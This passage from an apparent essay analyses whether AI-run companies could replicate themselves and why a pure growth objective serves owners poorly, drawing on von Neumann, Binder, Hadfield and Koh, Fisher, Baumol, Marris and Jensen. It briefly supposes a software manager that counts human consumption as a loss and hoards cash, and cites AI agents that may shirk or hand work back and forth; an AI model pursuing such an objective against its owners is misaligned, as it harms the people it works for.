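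None of them tested whether software could decide what a business is for, either. Luna came closest when it chose to open a gift shop, but that was a way to make the profit Andon Labs had asked for. Skyfall's target of doubling revenue is the closest to a growth objective, but Skyfall left the owner in charge of goals.

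## How automated production and whole companies could copy themselves

A company that needs no staff may still be unable to produce another like it. Premise 2 covers this extra step for machines and plants, and also for whole companies if the growth objective includes replication. Since the 1930s, economists have had a precise theory of how production can reproduce itself. They have less theory about how companies copy themselves, and much of what we know comes from chains like McDonald's.

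### Von Neumann's growth model

The theory of self-reproducing production comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first published in German in 1937. His model has a list of goods and a list of processes. Each process takes in a fixed bundle of goods at the start of a period, such as a year, and yields another bundle at the end. A steelworks, for instance, takes in ore, coal and a furnace, and yields steel and a slightly older furnace. Von Neumann accounts for wear and tear by treating a worn furnace as a different good from a new one. Production can be circular, as when steel goes into machines that make more steel.

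Suppose process i runs at intensity x_i, and at an intensity of one it uses a_ij units of good j and yields b_ij units. Now let every process expand by the same factor α each year. This works only if the economy makes enough of every good to cover next year's larger needs:

α × (sum of a_ij x_i over all processes) ≤ (sum of b_ij x_i over all processes), for every good j

The good that increases by the smallest percentage therefore limits growth. If industry ends the year with 50% more steel than it used up but only 10% more machine tools, it can't expand by more than 10%. It could grow faster by shifting effort from steel to tools, and it reaches its fastest balanced growth at the mix of processes where no such shift would help. Von Neumann proved that, on his assumptions, a solution always exists and every solution has the same growth factor. That factor depends only on which processes are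 technically possible. If it is less than one, the economy shrinks because it uses things up faster than it replaces them.

The assumptions are strong. Doubling every input doubles every output, and neither natural resources nor labour ever runs short. Workers consume only the necessities of life, and all other income is reinvested. Unlimited labour was clearly unrealistic in the 1930s, but it might be one of the more realistic assumptions in a fully automated economy, because robots are goods that factories can make.

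In this model, food for workers is an input, like coal. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model doesn't distinguish between producers and consumers. If robots replace the workers, food is no longer an input, and the model includes no other human consumption.

### Robots and steel

A small example shows how the growth rate follows from the technology. Suppose a robot mines and smelts enough ore for 4 tonnes of steel a year. Building a new robot takes 10 tonnes of last year's steel, and 90% of robots survive each year. If R is the number of robots, then:

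R next year = 0.9 × R this year + (4 × R last year) ÷ 10

If the fleet grows by the same factor g every year, this year's fleet is g times last year's, and next year's is g² times last year's. Dividing everything by last year's fleet gives:

g² = 0.9g + 0.4

The positive solution is about 1.226, so the fleet grows by 22.6% a year and doubles in about 3.4 years. As a check, suppose a fleet starts the year with 1,000 robots and 3,262 tonnes of steel made the year before. Over the year, 900 robots survive and the fleet builds 326 new ones from the steel, for a total of 1,226.

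Waiting for steel slows the growth of the robot fleet more than one might expect. Each year the robots produce enough steel to add 40% to the fleet, while wear removes 10%, so the fleet would grow by 30% a year if there were no delay between mining and building.

If people take 10% of the steel to make bicycles and bridges, the 0.4 in the equation becomes 0.36 and g falls to 1.20.

| Share of steel that people take | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
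|---|---|---|
| None | 1.226 | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 1.20 | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 1.084 | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 1.00 | Never |

When people take 75%, the remaining steel is just enough to replace the robots that wear out. Many people would be happy with that, since they would get three quarters of the steel every year for as long as the ore lasts. But a software manager with a pure growth objective would rank this economy last of the four. Its objective counts human consumption as a loss, so a tonne of steel made into bicycles is worth no more than a tonne left to rust. The manager might still supply bicycles if people did something useful in return, such as letting the robots use their land. The bicycles would then be an input to production, and the manager would have good reason to look for a way to get the land with less steel.

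### One missing part

Closure is the share of its own parts that a system can make. The robots in the example have complete closure because they need only steel. Suppose instead that each new robot also needs a chip, which the fleet can't make, and that an outside supplier sells 100 chips a year. The fleet can then add at most 100 robots a year, however much steel it has. Once it reaches 1,000 robots, it loses 100 a year to wear, so it stops growing. If the supplier expands by 5% a year, the fleet will eventually grow by 5% a year too.

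A high closure figure can therefore be misleading. If the chip weighed a few grams in a ten-tonne robot, the fleet would be more than 99.9% self-sufficient by weight, but the supply of chips would still limit how fast the fleet could grow. To remove that limit, the fleet would have to make chips itself, along with the machines that make chips and the parts for those machines.

Real robots have a similar problem with a more ordinary component, the reducer, which is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 reducers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the parts list of a humanoid with world production of each part. The world makes plenty of cameras, batteries and bearings, but only about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year. Each humanoid in the paper's example needs six of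 these, so even if all of them went to robots, factories could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is still about 30 times the number they built in 2025.

The shortage of reducers limits growth only temporarily. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could at least quadruple by 2030, and could rise 10 to 30 times if demand for robots suddenly soared. In von Neumann's terms, a reducer is a good that the economy can learn to make faster. A part that the economy has no way to make would limit growth for much longer.

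### How fast could robot-run industry double?

The steel example uses invented numbers, but governments publish real ones in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the American tables for 2017 to argue that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year without any new technology beyond the automation itself.

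The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* starts with what 398 industries buy from one another, then adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how quickly they wear out. It replaces workers with robots that cost $30,000 each and with computing from data centres, then finds the mix of industries that grows fastest when nobody consumes anything.

If plants run about as much as they do now, output in that mix doubles every 1.2 years. Running them day and night shortens the doubling time, while costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays lengthen it. With all of these included, it is still 1.2 years. It rises to 2.2 years when Binder lets people consume part of the output, based on a standard economic model of how much a society saves.

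This is far faster than ordinary economic growth, which takes decades to double output. Binder explains that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to work in them. Robots would remove that limit, and the economy could then shift towards industries that expand productive capacity. In his fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

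Today's economy is far from that mix, so the first doubling would take longer. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder starts from the actual American economy and keeps consumption at or above its present level. With realistic delays and saving, energy output takes about four to five years to double. The second doubling comes sooner because by then the economy has built up the industries it was short of.

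*The Industrial Explosion*, a separate analysis, also estimates that robots and other machines would take about a year to double in number, given current physical technology and AI that can do all cognitive work. It describes an earlier stage, before robots replace human workers, in which AI directs those workers and raises physical output about tenfold, because individual workers become more productive, organisations run better and more people move into manual jobs. Luna's shop in San Francisco is a very small example of AI-directed labour, and not a very productive one.

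| Source | What doubles | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* | Output of the fastest-growing mix of industries | Full automation, no consumption, plants running day and night, delays and higher resource costs | 1.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* | The same | The same, but people consume part of the output | 2.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* | Energy output, starting from today's economy | Full automation, consumption at or above today's level, construction delays | 4 to 5 years at first |
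| *The Industrial Explosion* | Robots and other machines | Current physical technology, AI does all cognitive work | About 1 year |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots built per year | Trend from 2022 to 2025, with human workers | 6 months for humanoids, about 8 years for robot arms |

Only the last row describes something that has happened, and it is hard to interpret. Humanoid robot production is growing from a tiny base, mostly to supply researchers and marketing departments. Production of robot arms, which already do useful work in factories, has been growing slowly.

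### How much to trust the estimates

Binder's result depends on full automation. He writes that today's AI systems fall well short of it and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly objected that the analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

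Human labour can itself be the missing part. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. He argues that because machines have freed them from the other 19, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and that by then somebody would probably have automated the last task. The arithmetic is right if people can move freely between tasks, but 20-fold looks too high if the last task is, say, repairing chip-making equipment, which most people would need years to learn.

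The tables could also hide a shortage of a single part, such as one kind of precision gear, because they treat every dollar of an industry's output as interchangeable. Computing costs are also uncertain, because Binder relies on an estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. When he makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the doubling time at current plant hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. That is reassuring, but the test covers only part of the plausible range.

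Apart from oil, raw materials seem less of a constraint than one might expect. Iron is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. But according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, there isn't enough recoverable oil left to build an economy five times the present size. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar panels with batteries, would avoid this limit but slow growth, with output doubling in roughly a year and a half, not counting construction delays.

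*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to such growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still warns against high confidence, because nobody knows how strongly governments will regulate AI, how quickly automation will come or how serious the physical bottlenecks will be. That seems about right. Nobody has yet built an industrial system that reproduces itself without people, but if machines could do all the work, the physical side of premise 2 would be quite plausible, and a doubling time of five years instead of one would barely affect the argument for a growth objective.

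In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder looks at what industry could leave out if it employed no one. A mining company would no longer have to buy its workers lunch, build offices for its managers or put driver's cabs on its trucks. Under a growth objective, these provisions for people count as costs, because the economy grows faster without them.

However, economists have a respectable argument for putting growth first, called the turnpike theorem after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long enough trip, a driver saves time by taking the motorway, even if it doesn't lead straight to the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 30 years should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to shoes near the end. This gives premise 3 some support, because growth would serve almost any distant aim. But the planner has to switch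 from growth to the final aim at some point, and an instruction to grow for ever doesn't include that switch.

### From an economy to a company

All these estimates are about whole economies, in which hundreds of industries supply one another. A single company, like the battery maker in Alexander's story, can't copy itself using only the batteries it makes. It has to sell batteries and buy another plant with the money, or take over its suppliers, and then their suppliers, until it can make nearly everything it needs. Taking over that many suppliers would make it far larger than any company that exists today.

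Economists have long asked why one big firm doesn't do all of the world's production. In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield, an expert on law and AI, and Koh, an economist, review the usual answers. People can communicate only so fast, and much of what they know is hard to put into words. Most people also dislike work to some extent, so somebody has to supervise them. As a firm grows, these problems eventually outweigh the benefits of being larger.

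Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits seem to come from human nature and might not apply to AI. Software agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can in principle give them goals that leave no reason to shirk. The firm can also train agents further on the data they produce as they work, then give every copy the improvement. If that makes each extra unit cheaper to produce, the biggest firm gets an advantage that grows with its size. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which the cost of keeping very different skills inside one firm gradually falls, until the economy changes abruptly from many specialised firms to a few giants that operate across many industries.

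They make this conditional on AI agents being better than people at coordinating and at resolving conflicting incentives. They also warn that nobody can be sure what a trained AI system is aiming at, so it is risky to assume that it won't shirk. The trials so far give some reason for doubt. Two of Skyfall's agents kept handing each other the same website update, and Anthropic's AI chief executive was far too generous to customers. Those systems were early and fairly crude, but their failures look a lot like the coordination problems that AI agents are supposed to avoid.

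### Copying managers and teams

A company could also copy itself by creating a separate company that works the same way. Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes how this might happen. A company today can't copy its best engineer, but if the engineer were an AI system, the company could run as many copies as it could afford computers for, each with the same skills and judgment. The cost of training would be spread across thousands of copies, so it would also make sense to train them much more deeply than any human employee.

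Patel thinks the same would apply to groups. If a small team works unusually well together, its owner could copy the whole team for a thousand other projects. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, handle its negotiations and answer its customers, while a central version learned from all of them. An AI version of Elon Musk could start a hundred hardware companies in different industries. Companies made of people can't reproduce like this, a point Patel takes from the writer Gwern Branwen.

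His 25% confidence applies to this whole scenario, which also assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can. If the original has weaknesses, the copies will have them too. Hadfield and Koh raise a more serious concern, that when many firms use copies of the same agent, their mistakes may add up instead of cancelling out. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the stock market and which automated trading probably made worse.

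Copying would also be easier within a company than between rivals. Patel expects that General Motors could one day match the skill of Tesla's engineers by running equally good software, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's self-driving program or the records of millions of hours of driving behind it. Tesla could give both to a new company of its own on the first day, while competitors might need years to build their own.

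### How chains copy a business

Companies made of people can copy some things. In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski studied businesses that open many similar outlets, an approach they associate with McDonald's. They argued that the hard part is discovering what the company's formula is, which has to happen before the company can repeat it. Other researchers had tended to treat the approach as simple repetition. A successful restaurant has many routines that depend on one another, and its owner may not know whether customers come because of the kitchen layout, say, or the school across the road.

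A chain therefore needs to learn which features of the original are worth copying and how to recreate them elsewhere. It learns this mostly by opening outlets and correcting what goes wrong. A working outlet remains a useful template even after the company has written its manuals, because it contains details that nobody thought to write down.

Software would make part of copying a company much easier. A chain has to choose what to copy because training people in every detail is slow and expensive. A software manager can copy all of its own instructions, records and routines exactly, including those whose purpose nobody understands. That might remove much of the difficulty for an online business. A company copying a shop or a factory would still have to find out how much of the original's success came from the software and how much from its location.

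### What does not copy

Even a perfect copy of a company's management would need some things from outside. Andon Labs could start a second Luna in minutes, but a second Andon Market would need another lease. A mine is even harder to duplicate, because a company can copy its software and machines but not its ore. As companies multiply, they also bid against one another for good sites, so each new copy may cost more than the last.

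Licences usually belong to a particular company or place, and a new plant needs its own permits. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may also require licences for AI agents that work in fields such as law or finance. Replication would stay cheap if a regulator approved an agent once and let its owner run any number of copies. But if the regulator had to inspect each copy where it would work, a company could multiply only as fast as inspectors could check the copies.

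When a company copies itself, its customers don't double. A second vending machine in the same office mostly takes sales from the first, however well its software works. A copy can succeed in a new town where people want the same things, but a chain eventually runs out of towns. The fleet in the robot example avoids this problem because it uses all the steel it makes, but a company that sells chocolate milk needs outside customers.

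Reputation can spread to copies, but only in part. A new outlet with a famous name benefits from customers' experience elsewhere, which is much of what a franchise owner pays for. But if one outlet poisons its customers, the others can lose theirs too. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents still lack a basic requirement for reputation, a system of registered identities and lasting records. Without one, a buyer can't tell whether a new copy comes from an honest company or from one that has just abandoned its old name.

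A company that can't copy these things can sometimes buy them. Skyfall bought small online businesses for Steve to run because each came with customers and a name that some people already knew. A software manager with a growth objective might do this repeatedly, although buying existing businesses adds nothing to the economy's productive capacity.

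## When a formula can stand in for owners' judgment, and why growth is a poor one

Andon Labs told its agents to make money, and Skyfall wanted Steve to double revenue. In each case a person picked the target and could change it later. Premise 3 is that nobody would need to set targets, because growth is a sufficient goal for a company. Economists have a well-developed theory of when owners can leave their decisions to a formula, and it supports this premise more than one might expect. But the formula it supports is maximizing market value, and pursuing growth often leads to the opposite decision.

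### Why owners with different tastes can agree

The American economist Irving Fisher set out the main result in 1930. Economists call it the separation theorem because it separates a company's decisions about production from its owners' decisions about spending.

Suppose Ruth and Tom each own half of the battery company. Ruth is 80 and wants money now, while Tom is 30 and saving for old age. The company has $10 million in cash, which it could pay out today or spend on a project that is certain to return $12 million in a year. Anyone can borrow or lend at 8%.

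Ruth and Tom both want the project. If it goes ahead, Ruth will receive $6 million in a year and can borrow $5.56 million against that today, more than the $5 million she would get from a payout. Tom will have $6 million in a year, compared with $5.4 million if he took his $5 million now and lent it. If the project returned only $10.5 million, Ruth could borrow just $4.86 million and Tom would end up with $5.25 million, so they would both refuse it.

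The manager doesn't need to know anything about Ruth or Tom. The 8% rate converts next year's money into today's, and each of them can divide the total between the two years as they like. A larger total buys more of whatever they want, so they agree that the company should maximize it. That total is the company's market value plus any cash it pays out.

The same reasoning covers risk if markets are complete, meaning that for every circumstance that matters, people can buy a claim that pays a dollar if it happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a claim that pays if lithium is cheap next year costs 50 cents, and one that pays if it is expensive costs 42 cents. A plant that would return $10 million if lithium is cheap and $4 million if it is expensive is then worth $5 million plus $1.68 million, or $6.68 million. Even if Ruth is convinced that lithium will be expensive, she should want the company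 to build the plant for anything less than $6.68 million, because she can sell her share of the cheap-lithium payoff and buy more claims that pay if lithium is expensive.

The result also requires competition, meaning that the company is too small for its choices to change the prices its owners face. When all these conditions hold, a software manager could maximise market value for ever without consulting anyone, and the owners would have no reason to object. *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (Hart, 1979) showed that owners want market value maximised even when markets are incomplete, as long as each firm is negligible compared with the economy.

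This is the best available argument for replacing owners' judgment with a rule, and it is a serious challenge to the view that only people can direct a company. But it doesn't support using growth as that rule, because the battery company should expand if the project returns $12 million and shrink if it returns $10.5 million.

### Risks that have no price

Real markets lack many of these claims. For example, nobody sells one that pays out if a new battery chemistry turns out to be a dead end in 2040. Zierhut and Hara explain in *Shareholder Unanimity* (2025), a survey of fifty years of work on the problem, that profit is then no longer well defined. A manager can't add up the value of a plan when part of what it yields has no price. Existing prices are consistent with many valuations of the unpriced part, and owners can reasonably disagree about which to use.

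Every plan open to the company still has a market price if investors could reproduce its payoff by combining assets they can already trade, a condition economists call spanning. A company deciding how much ore to dig from a gold mine probably comes close to meeting it, because investors already trade the risk of a fall in the gold price, but a laboratory developing an unfamiliar kind of battery probably doesn't. The formula therefore works best for companies that do what other companies already do, which makes it somewhat better suited to a company that plans to make copies of itself.

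When a company's plan has no market price, Hart and Grossman (1979) propose in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* that the manager ask what the plan is worth to each owner. The manager then averages the answers, weighting each by the owner's share of the company.

Suppose a plan costs $4 million and will pay $10 million next year if some event occurs that nobody can insure against. Tom now owns 60% of the company and Ruth 40%. Tom would pay 30 cents today for a dollar in that event. Ruth would pay 80 cents, because the same event would wipe out her pension. The payoff is therefore worth $3 million to Tom and $8 million to Ruth. The average weighted by ownership is $5 million, which is more than the cost, so the plan should go ahead. By their own valuations, Tom loses $600,000 on his share and Ruth gains $1.6 million on hers. If Ruth pays Tom $1 million, they both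 gain. Hart and Grossman assume that the manager can arrange payments like this between the owners.

Software could do the sum instantly, but it would have to get the 30 cents and the 80 cents from Tom and Ruth. It would also have to ask them again whenever their circumstances changed, and check for dishonest answers, since Ruth would pay less if she pretended not to care very much. So the owners would still have to make most of the judgments that go into this formula, even if software did the arithmetic.

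Zierhut and Hara stress that agreement among owners is not a standard of social welfare, because a plan can suit every shareholder and still be bad for everyone else. If the company is big enough to move prices, its original owners may even agree on a plan because it exploits outsiders.

### Owners as customers and neighbours

Owners also disagree when the company affects them other than through their shares. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of General Motors shareholders who buy cars and would like GM to charge less, or who work at GM and would like higher wages. Someone who owns a millionth of a carmaker gets $100 from a price rise that adds $100 million to its profit. If the same rise adds $500 to the price of the car she was about to buy, she has good reason to oppose it. A fully automated company has no workers,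 so the conflict over wages disappears, but the conflict over prices remains as long as people are customers.

Pollution divides owners in a similar way. A shareholder who lives downstream of the battery plant may lose more on her house than she gains in dividends from a cheaper, dirtier process, while a shareholder on another continent only gets the dividends. The company's market value reflects the dividends but not the loss on the house.

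Hart and Zingales are more interested in owners who suffer no harm themselves but care about people who do. In their example, a company can make a profit of $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage to others. The clean option is better overall, because the dirty one leaves only $90 after subtracting the damage. An owner would vote for the clean option if she counted a dollar of damage to strangers as more than five sixths of a dollar of her own, because the $60 of damage would then outweigh the extra $50 of profit. A manager who maximises market value would choose the dirty option whatever the owners thought.

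Even if most owners want the clean option, a takeover can defeat them. While the company is clean, its shares are worth $100. A buyer who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that anyone who holds out will get less later. Each small shareholder knows her decision is very unlikely to change the outcome, so she may as well take the $120. The buyer then switches to the dirty process and owns a company worth $150. A well-meaning buyer can't profit from doing the opposite, because she would pay $150 for a company worth $100 once it is clean. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They add that American court decisions and company defences have made such bids much harder.

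### Friedman, Jensen and the case for one score

For Milton Friedman, too, profit is the right target only because most owners want it. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), often remembered for the claim that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, treats an executive as the owners' employee, who should run the business according to their desires. That "generally" means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. But if a group of people set up a company to run a hospital or a school, he says, its manager should aim to provide those services.

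He objects to executives who spend company money on causes they choose themselves. He compares this to a tax on shareholders, customers or workers, imposed by an unelected person who may know a lot about making batteries but nothing about fighting inflation. Shareholders who want to support a cause can do it with their own money.

Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where a dollar from the company does as much good as a dollar from a shareholder, but not where the business activity itself does the damage. For example, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings might achieve much more if Walmart stopped selling high-capacity gun magazines than if she gave her share of the profit to a gun-control campaign. The polluting company can prevent $60 of damage by giving up $50 of profit, but its shareholders may undo much less damage if they spend that $50 on cleaning up the river afterwards.

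Friedman would leave pollution to governments, and he objects that when some shareholders push a company towards a cause, they make the others contribute against their will. Hart and Zingales reply that politics works badly and that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into a regulation. They would let shareholders vote. Friedman is right that a vote overrules some shareholders, but so does a policy of always choosing the $150 that comes with pollution. Investors do seem to want a say. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value.

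Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, And The Corporate Objective Function*, defends a single objective on more practical grounds. He criticises the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that rates a company on several measures, because it doesn't produce one overall score. Without one, he argues, there is no clear way to tell good performance from bad. Hart and Zingales share some of this worry, since a board free to weigh ethical concerns can use them to disguise its own interests.

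People can also use a single score to disguise their own choices. When Martin Shkreli's company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, he said the law obliged him to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law and could easily have kept the price down.

Jensen's point probably applies more strongly to a software manager than to a human one, because software that maximises needs some way to rank its options. But his point supports having a single score and gives little reason to choose any particular one. Even the number of bricks in the company's walls would give a clear ranking. Fisher's reasoning shows when owners with different tastes would all choose market value, but growth has no comparable argument behind it.

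Owners probably can't write down everything they care about and fix it in advance. Hart and Zingales consider a founder who writes the clean decision into the company's charter. They think this is probably infeasible, because the right decision depends on future circumstances that are hard to describe, and because courts might not uphold the charter if enough later shareholders wanted to change it. People who specify goals for AI systems face much the same difficulty. A growth objective is easy to write only because it ignores those circumstances.

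### A $100 million plant

The battery company has another $100 million in cash. It could build a plant that would earn $5 million a year forever, after upkeep. Investors can earn 8% a year elsewhere at similar risk.

At that rate the plant is worth $62.5 million, so building it would leave the owners $37.5 million poorer. As with the earlier $10 million plant, a manager who maximises value would pay out the cash, while one told to increase capacity would build the plant.

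The loss is easy to miss because the company's revenue, profit and capacity would all rise. The accounts would not show the $8 million a year that the owners could have earned with the same money. The plant would have to earn that much to be worth building, but a manager whose only target was capacity would accept $5 million, $1 million or nothing if it had no better way to add capacity.

The plant might still do some good by making batteries cheaper for everyone. That could be a decent reason to build it, and a government might even subsidise it. But the plant would add the same amount towards a capacity target whether or not people benefited from the batteries.

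### Baumol's profit floor

The idea that companies pursue size dates back to at least the late 1950s, when the American economist William Baumol suggested that large companies maximise sales, subject to earning enough profit to keep their shareholders content.

Suppose the battery company can sell 30,000 batteries a year at $70, 40,000 at $60 or 50,000 at $50, and each battery costs $40 to make.

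| Aim | Price | Batteries sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | $70 | 30,000 | $2.1 million | $900,000 |
| Highest revenue, with profit of at least $800,000 | $60 | 40,000 | $2.4 million | $800,000 |
| Highest revenue | $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |

Customers benefit because they get more batteries at a lower price. But suppose the cost of a battery rises to $60. A manager who maximises revenue alone would keep selling 50,000 at $50 and lose $500,000 a year, because the target doesn't include costs. The profit floor keeps Baumol's company in business, and somebody has to decide how high it should be.

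### Marris and the threat of takeover

In the 1960s, the British economist Robin Marris described managers who want their company to grow as fast as possible but fear a takeover. A company that grows fast earns less on each dollar of assets, because it has to spend more on advertising, cut prices to win new customers and put inexperienced people in charge of new plants. It also has to reinvest more of its earnings.

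In an invented example of the pattern that concerned Marris, a company has $100 million of assets and would earn $12 million a year if it didn't grow. Growth reduces that profit by $0.2 million times the square of the growth rate in per cent, so growing at 3% costs $1.8 million. The company pays out whatever it doesn't reinvest, and investors want a return of 8%. Its market value is then next year's payout divided by the difference between 8% and the growth rate.

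| Growth a year | Profit | Reinvested | Paid to owners | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.0m | $0 | $12.0m | $150m |
| 1.4% | $11.6m | $1.4m | $10.2m | $155m |
| 3% | $10.2m | $3.0m | $7.2m | $144m |
| Just under 4.5% | $8.0m | $4.5m | $3.5m | $100m |
| About 5.6% | $5.6m | $5.6m | $0 | $0 |

A little growth is good for the owners, and the company is worth most when it grows at about 1.4% a year. Beyond that point, extra growth lowers dividends and the share price. At just under 4.5%, somebody could buy the company for $120 million and raise its value to $155 million by slowing its growth. Marris's managers stop before such a takeover becomes too tempting. If nothing stopped them, they could reach 5.6% by reinvesting every dollar and never paying the owners anything.

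The growth economist Robert Solow compared growth-seeking and value-seeking firms in a 1971 book chapter, *Some Implications of Alternative Criteria for the Firm*. He begins by warning that there will probably never be a simple answer to what a firm maximises. A large company may be unable to maximise anything, because its departments and committees want different things and get their way to different degrees.

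That muddle gives owners some protection. If a chief executive is obsessed with size, a finance director may be obsessed with costs, and the company ends up somewhere in between. A software manager whose copies all share one objective would have no colleague with a different aim. It might be the first manager able to maximise growth, and it could get much closer to the bottom row of the table than any human manager has.

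Owners might also struggle to tell which kind of manager they have. Suppose better technology raises the profit of the non-growing company from $12 million to $13 million. Both managers would respond by expanding faster. The value-seeking manager would raise growth from about 1.4% to 1.8%, and the growth-seeking manager, who keeps market value at $100 million, would raise it from just under 4.5% to 5%. They differ most clearly in how much cash they return to the owners, so owners should watch those payments.

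In Baumol's account, the need to earn a minimum profit limits a company's pursuit of growth, and in Marris's, the fear of a takeover does. Premise 3 holds only if growth is sufficient without any such limit. Even if growth-seeking companies outlasted the others, that wouldn't make them any better for their owners.

### What companies did with spare cash

The best-known evidence about managers who pursue growth comes from Michael Jensen. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) calls Jensen's work on the principal-agent problem the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash a company has left after funding every project worth more than it costs. If the battery company has nothing better to build than the $5 million plant, its whole $100 million is free cash flow.

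Jensen argues that managers have strong reasons to keep such money. A bigger company gives them more power and usually more pay. It also creates the senior posts they need to reward middle managers with promotions. So people have long run companies on something like a growth objective, and shareholders have mostly regarded this as a problem.

Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the oil companies had more cash than they could use well. Demand then fell and the industry needed to shrink, but it kept spending heavily on exploration. Jensen reports estimates that each dollar spent on finding and developing oil produced from under 60 cents to 90 cents of value. The battery plant, at 62.5 cents on the dollar, would be near the bottom of that range. Between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's share price tended to fall when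 it announced more exploration, whereas other industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced more investment.

The oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker called Vydec. Jensen counts purchases like these among the least successful of the decade, though he attributes some of the failures to bad luck. He also argues that overpaying for another business is less wasteful than drilling a useless well, because the money goes to that business's former shareholders, who can put it to better use.

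Oil in these years is close to an ideal case for Jensen's theory, so it can't show how common the problem is. Share prices also reflect what investors expected from the exploration, which may differ from what the wells eventually produced. Still, the argument gets some support from what happened when Phillips, Unocal and Arco bought back shares, raised dividends and cut investment. Phillips and Unocal did so because they faced takeovers. Shareholders in the three companies gained between 20% and 35% of the companies' market value, or $6.6 billion in total.

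Takeovers were becoming a serious threat to managers at the time. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen puts the value of takeovers and similar deals at a record $122 billion in 1984 and about $180 billion a year in 1985 and 1986. His other remedy was debt. A board can cut a dividend when it wants the money for a new plant, but if it misses an interest payment, the lenders can take the company to a bankruptcy court. Borrowing to buy back shares therefore forces managers to pay out future cash. Jensen didn't recommend this for every company, and thought it mattered less for young ones that had plenty of profitable projects and no spare cash.

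Successful companies now normally reach a stage where they return cash to shareholders. Companies at this stage dominate the stock market by both value and earnings, according to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*. A permanent growth objective would keep a company from ever reaching it. Growth might be a useful goal for a young company with good projects, but people would need to withdraw it later.

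### Which quantity, and by when

So far the growth-seeking manager has had a clear instruction to increase capacity. An instruction simply to "grow" would leave open what it should do with the $100 million. Suppose it has three ways to spend the money:

- the battery plant, which would bring in $60 million of revenue a year and $5 million of profit
- a company that resells other firms' batteries, with revenue of $400 million and profit of $2 million
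- shares in other companies, which would earn about $8 million a year on average

| What the manager must increase | What it does with the $100 million |
|---|---|
| Productive capacity next year | Builds the plant |
| Revenue next year | Buys the reseller |
| Profit next year | Buys the shares |
| Assets, recorded at what they cost | Any of the three, since each adds the same amount |
| The owners' wealth | Buys the shares or pays out the cash, since the plant is worth $62.5 million and the reseller $25 million |

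The first four rows are all growth objectives in the ordinary sense, and an accountant could check any of them, but they lead to very different companies. One makes batteries, another moves boxes, and a third is an investment fund that also has a battery business.

The time horizon makes as much difference. A manager told to maximise capacity next year builds the plant, but one told to maximise capacity in 20 years buys shares instead if they return 8% a year. Building the plant and spending the profits on more plants like it would increase capacity by 5% a year, giving the equivalent of about 2.7 plants after 20 years. The shares would grow to $466 million, enough for nearly 4.7 plants at today's prices. Until the deadline, this manager behaves much like one that maximises value, except that it pays nothing out. It then spends the whole $466 million on plants worth $291 million.

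Removing the deadline makes things worse. Waiting 21 years leads to more capacity than waiting 20, and waiting 22 leads to more still, so a manager told to maximise capacity eventually always has a reason to put off building. An instruction to grow as fast as possible now avoids the delay, but it again favours building the plant that loses $37.5 million.

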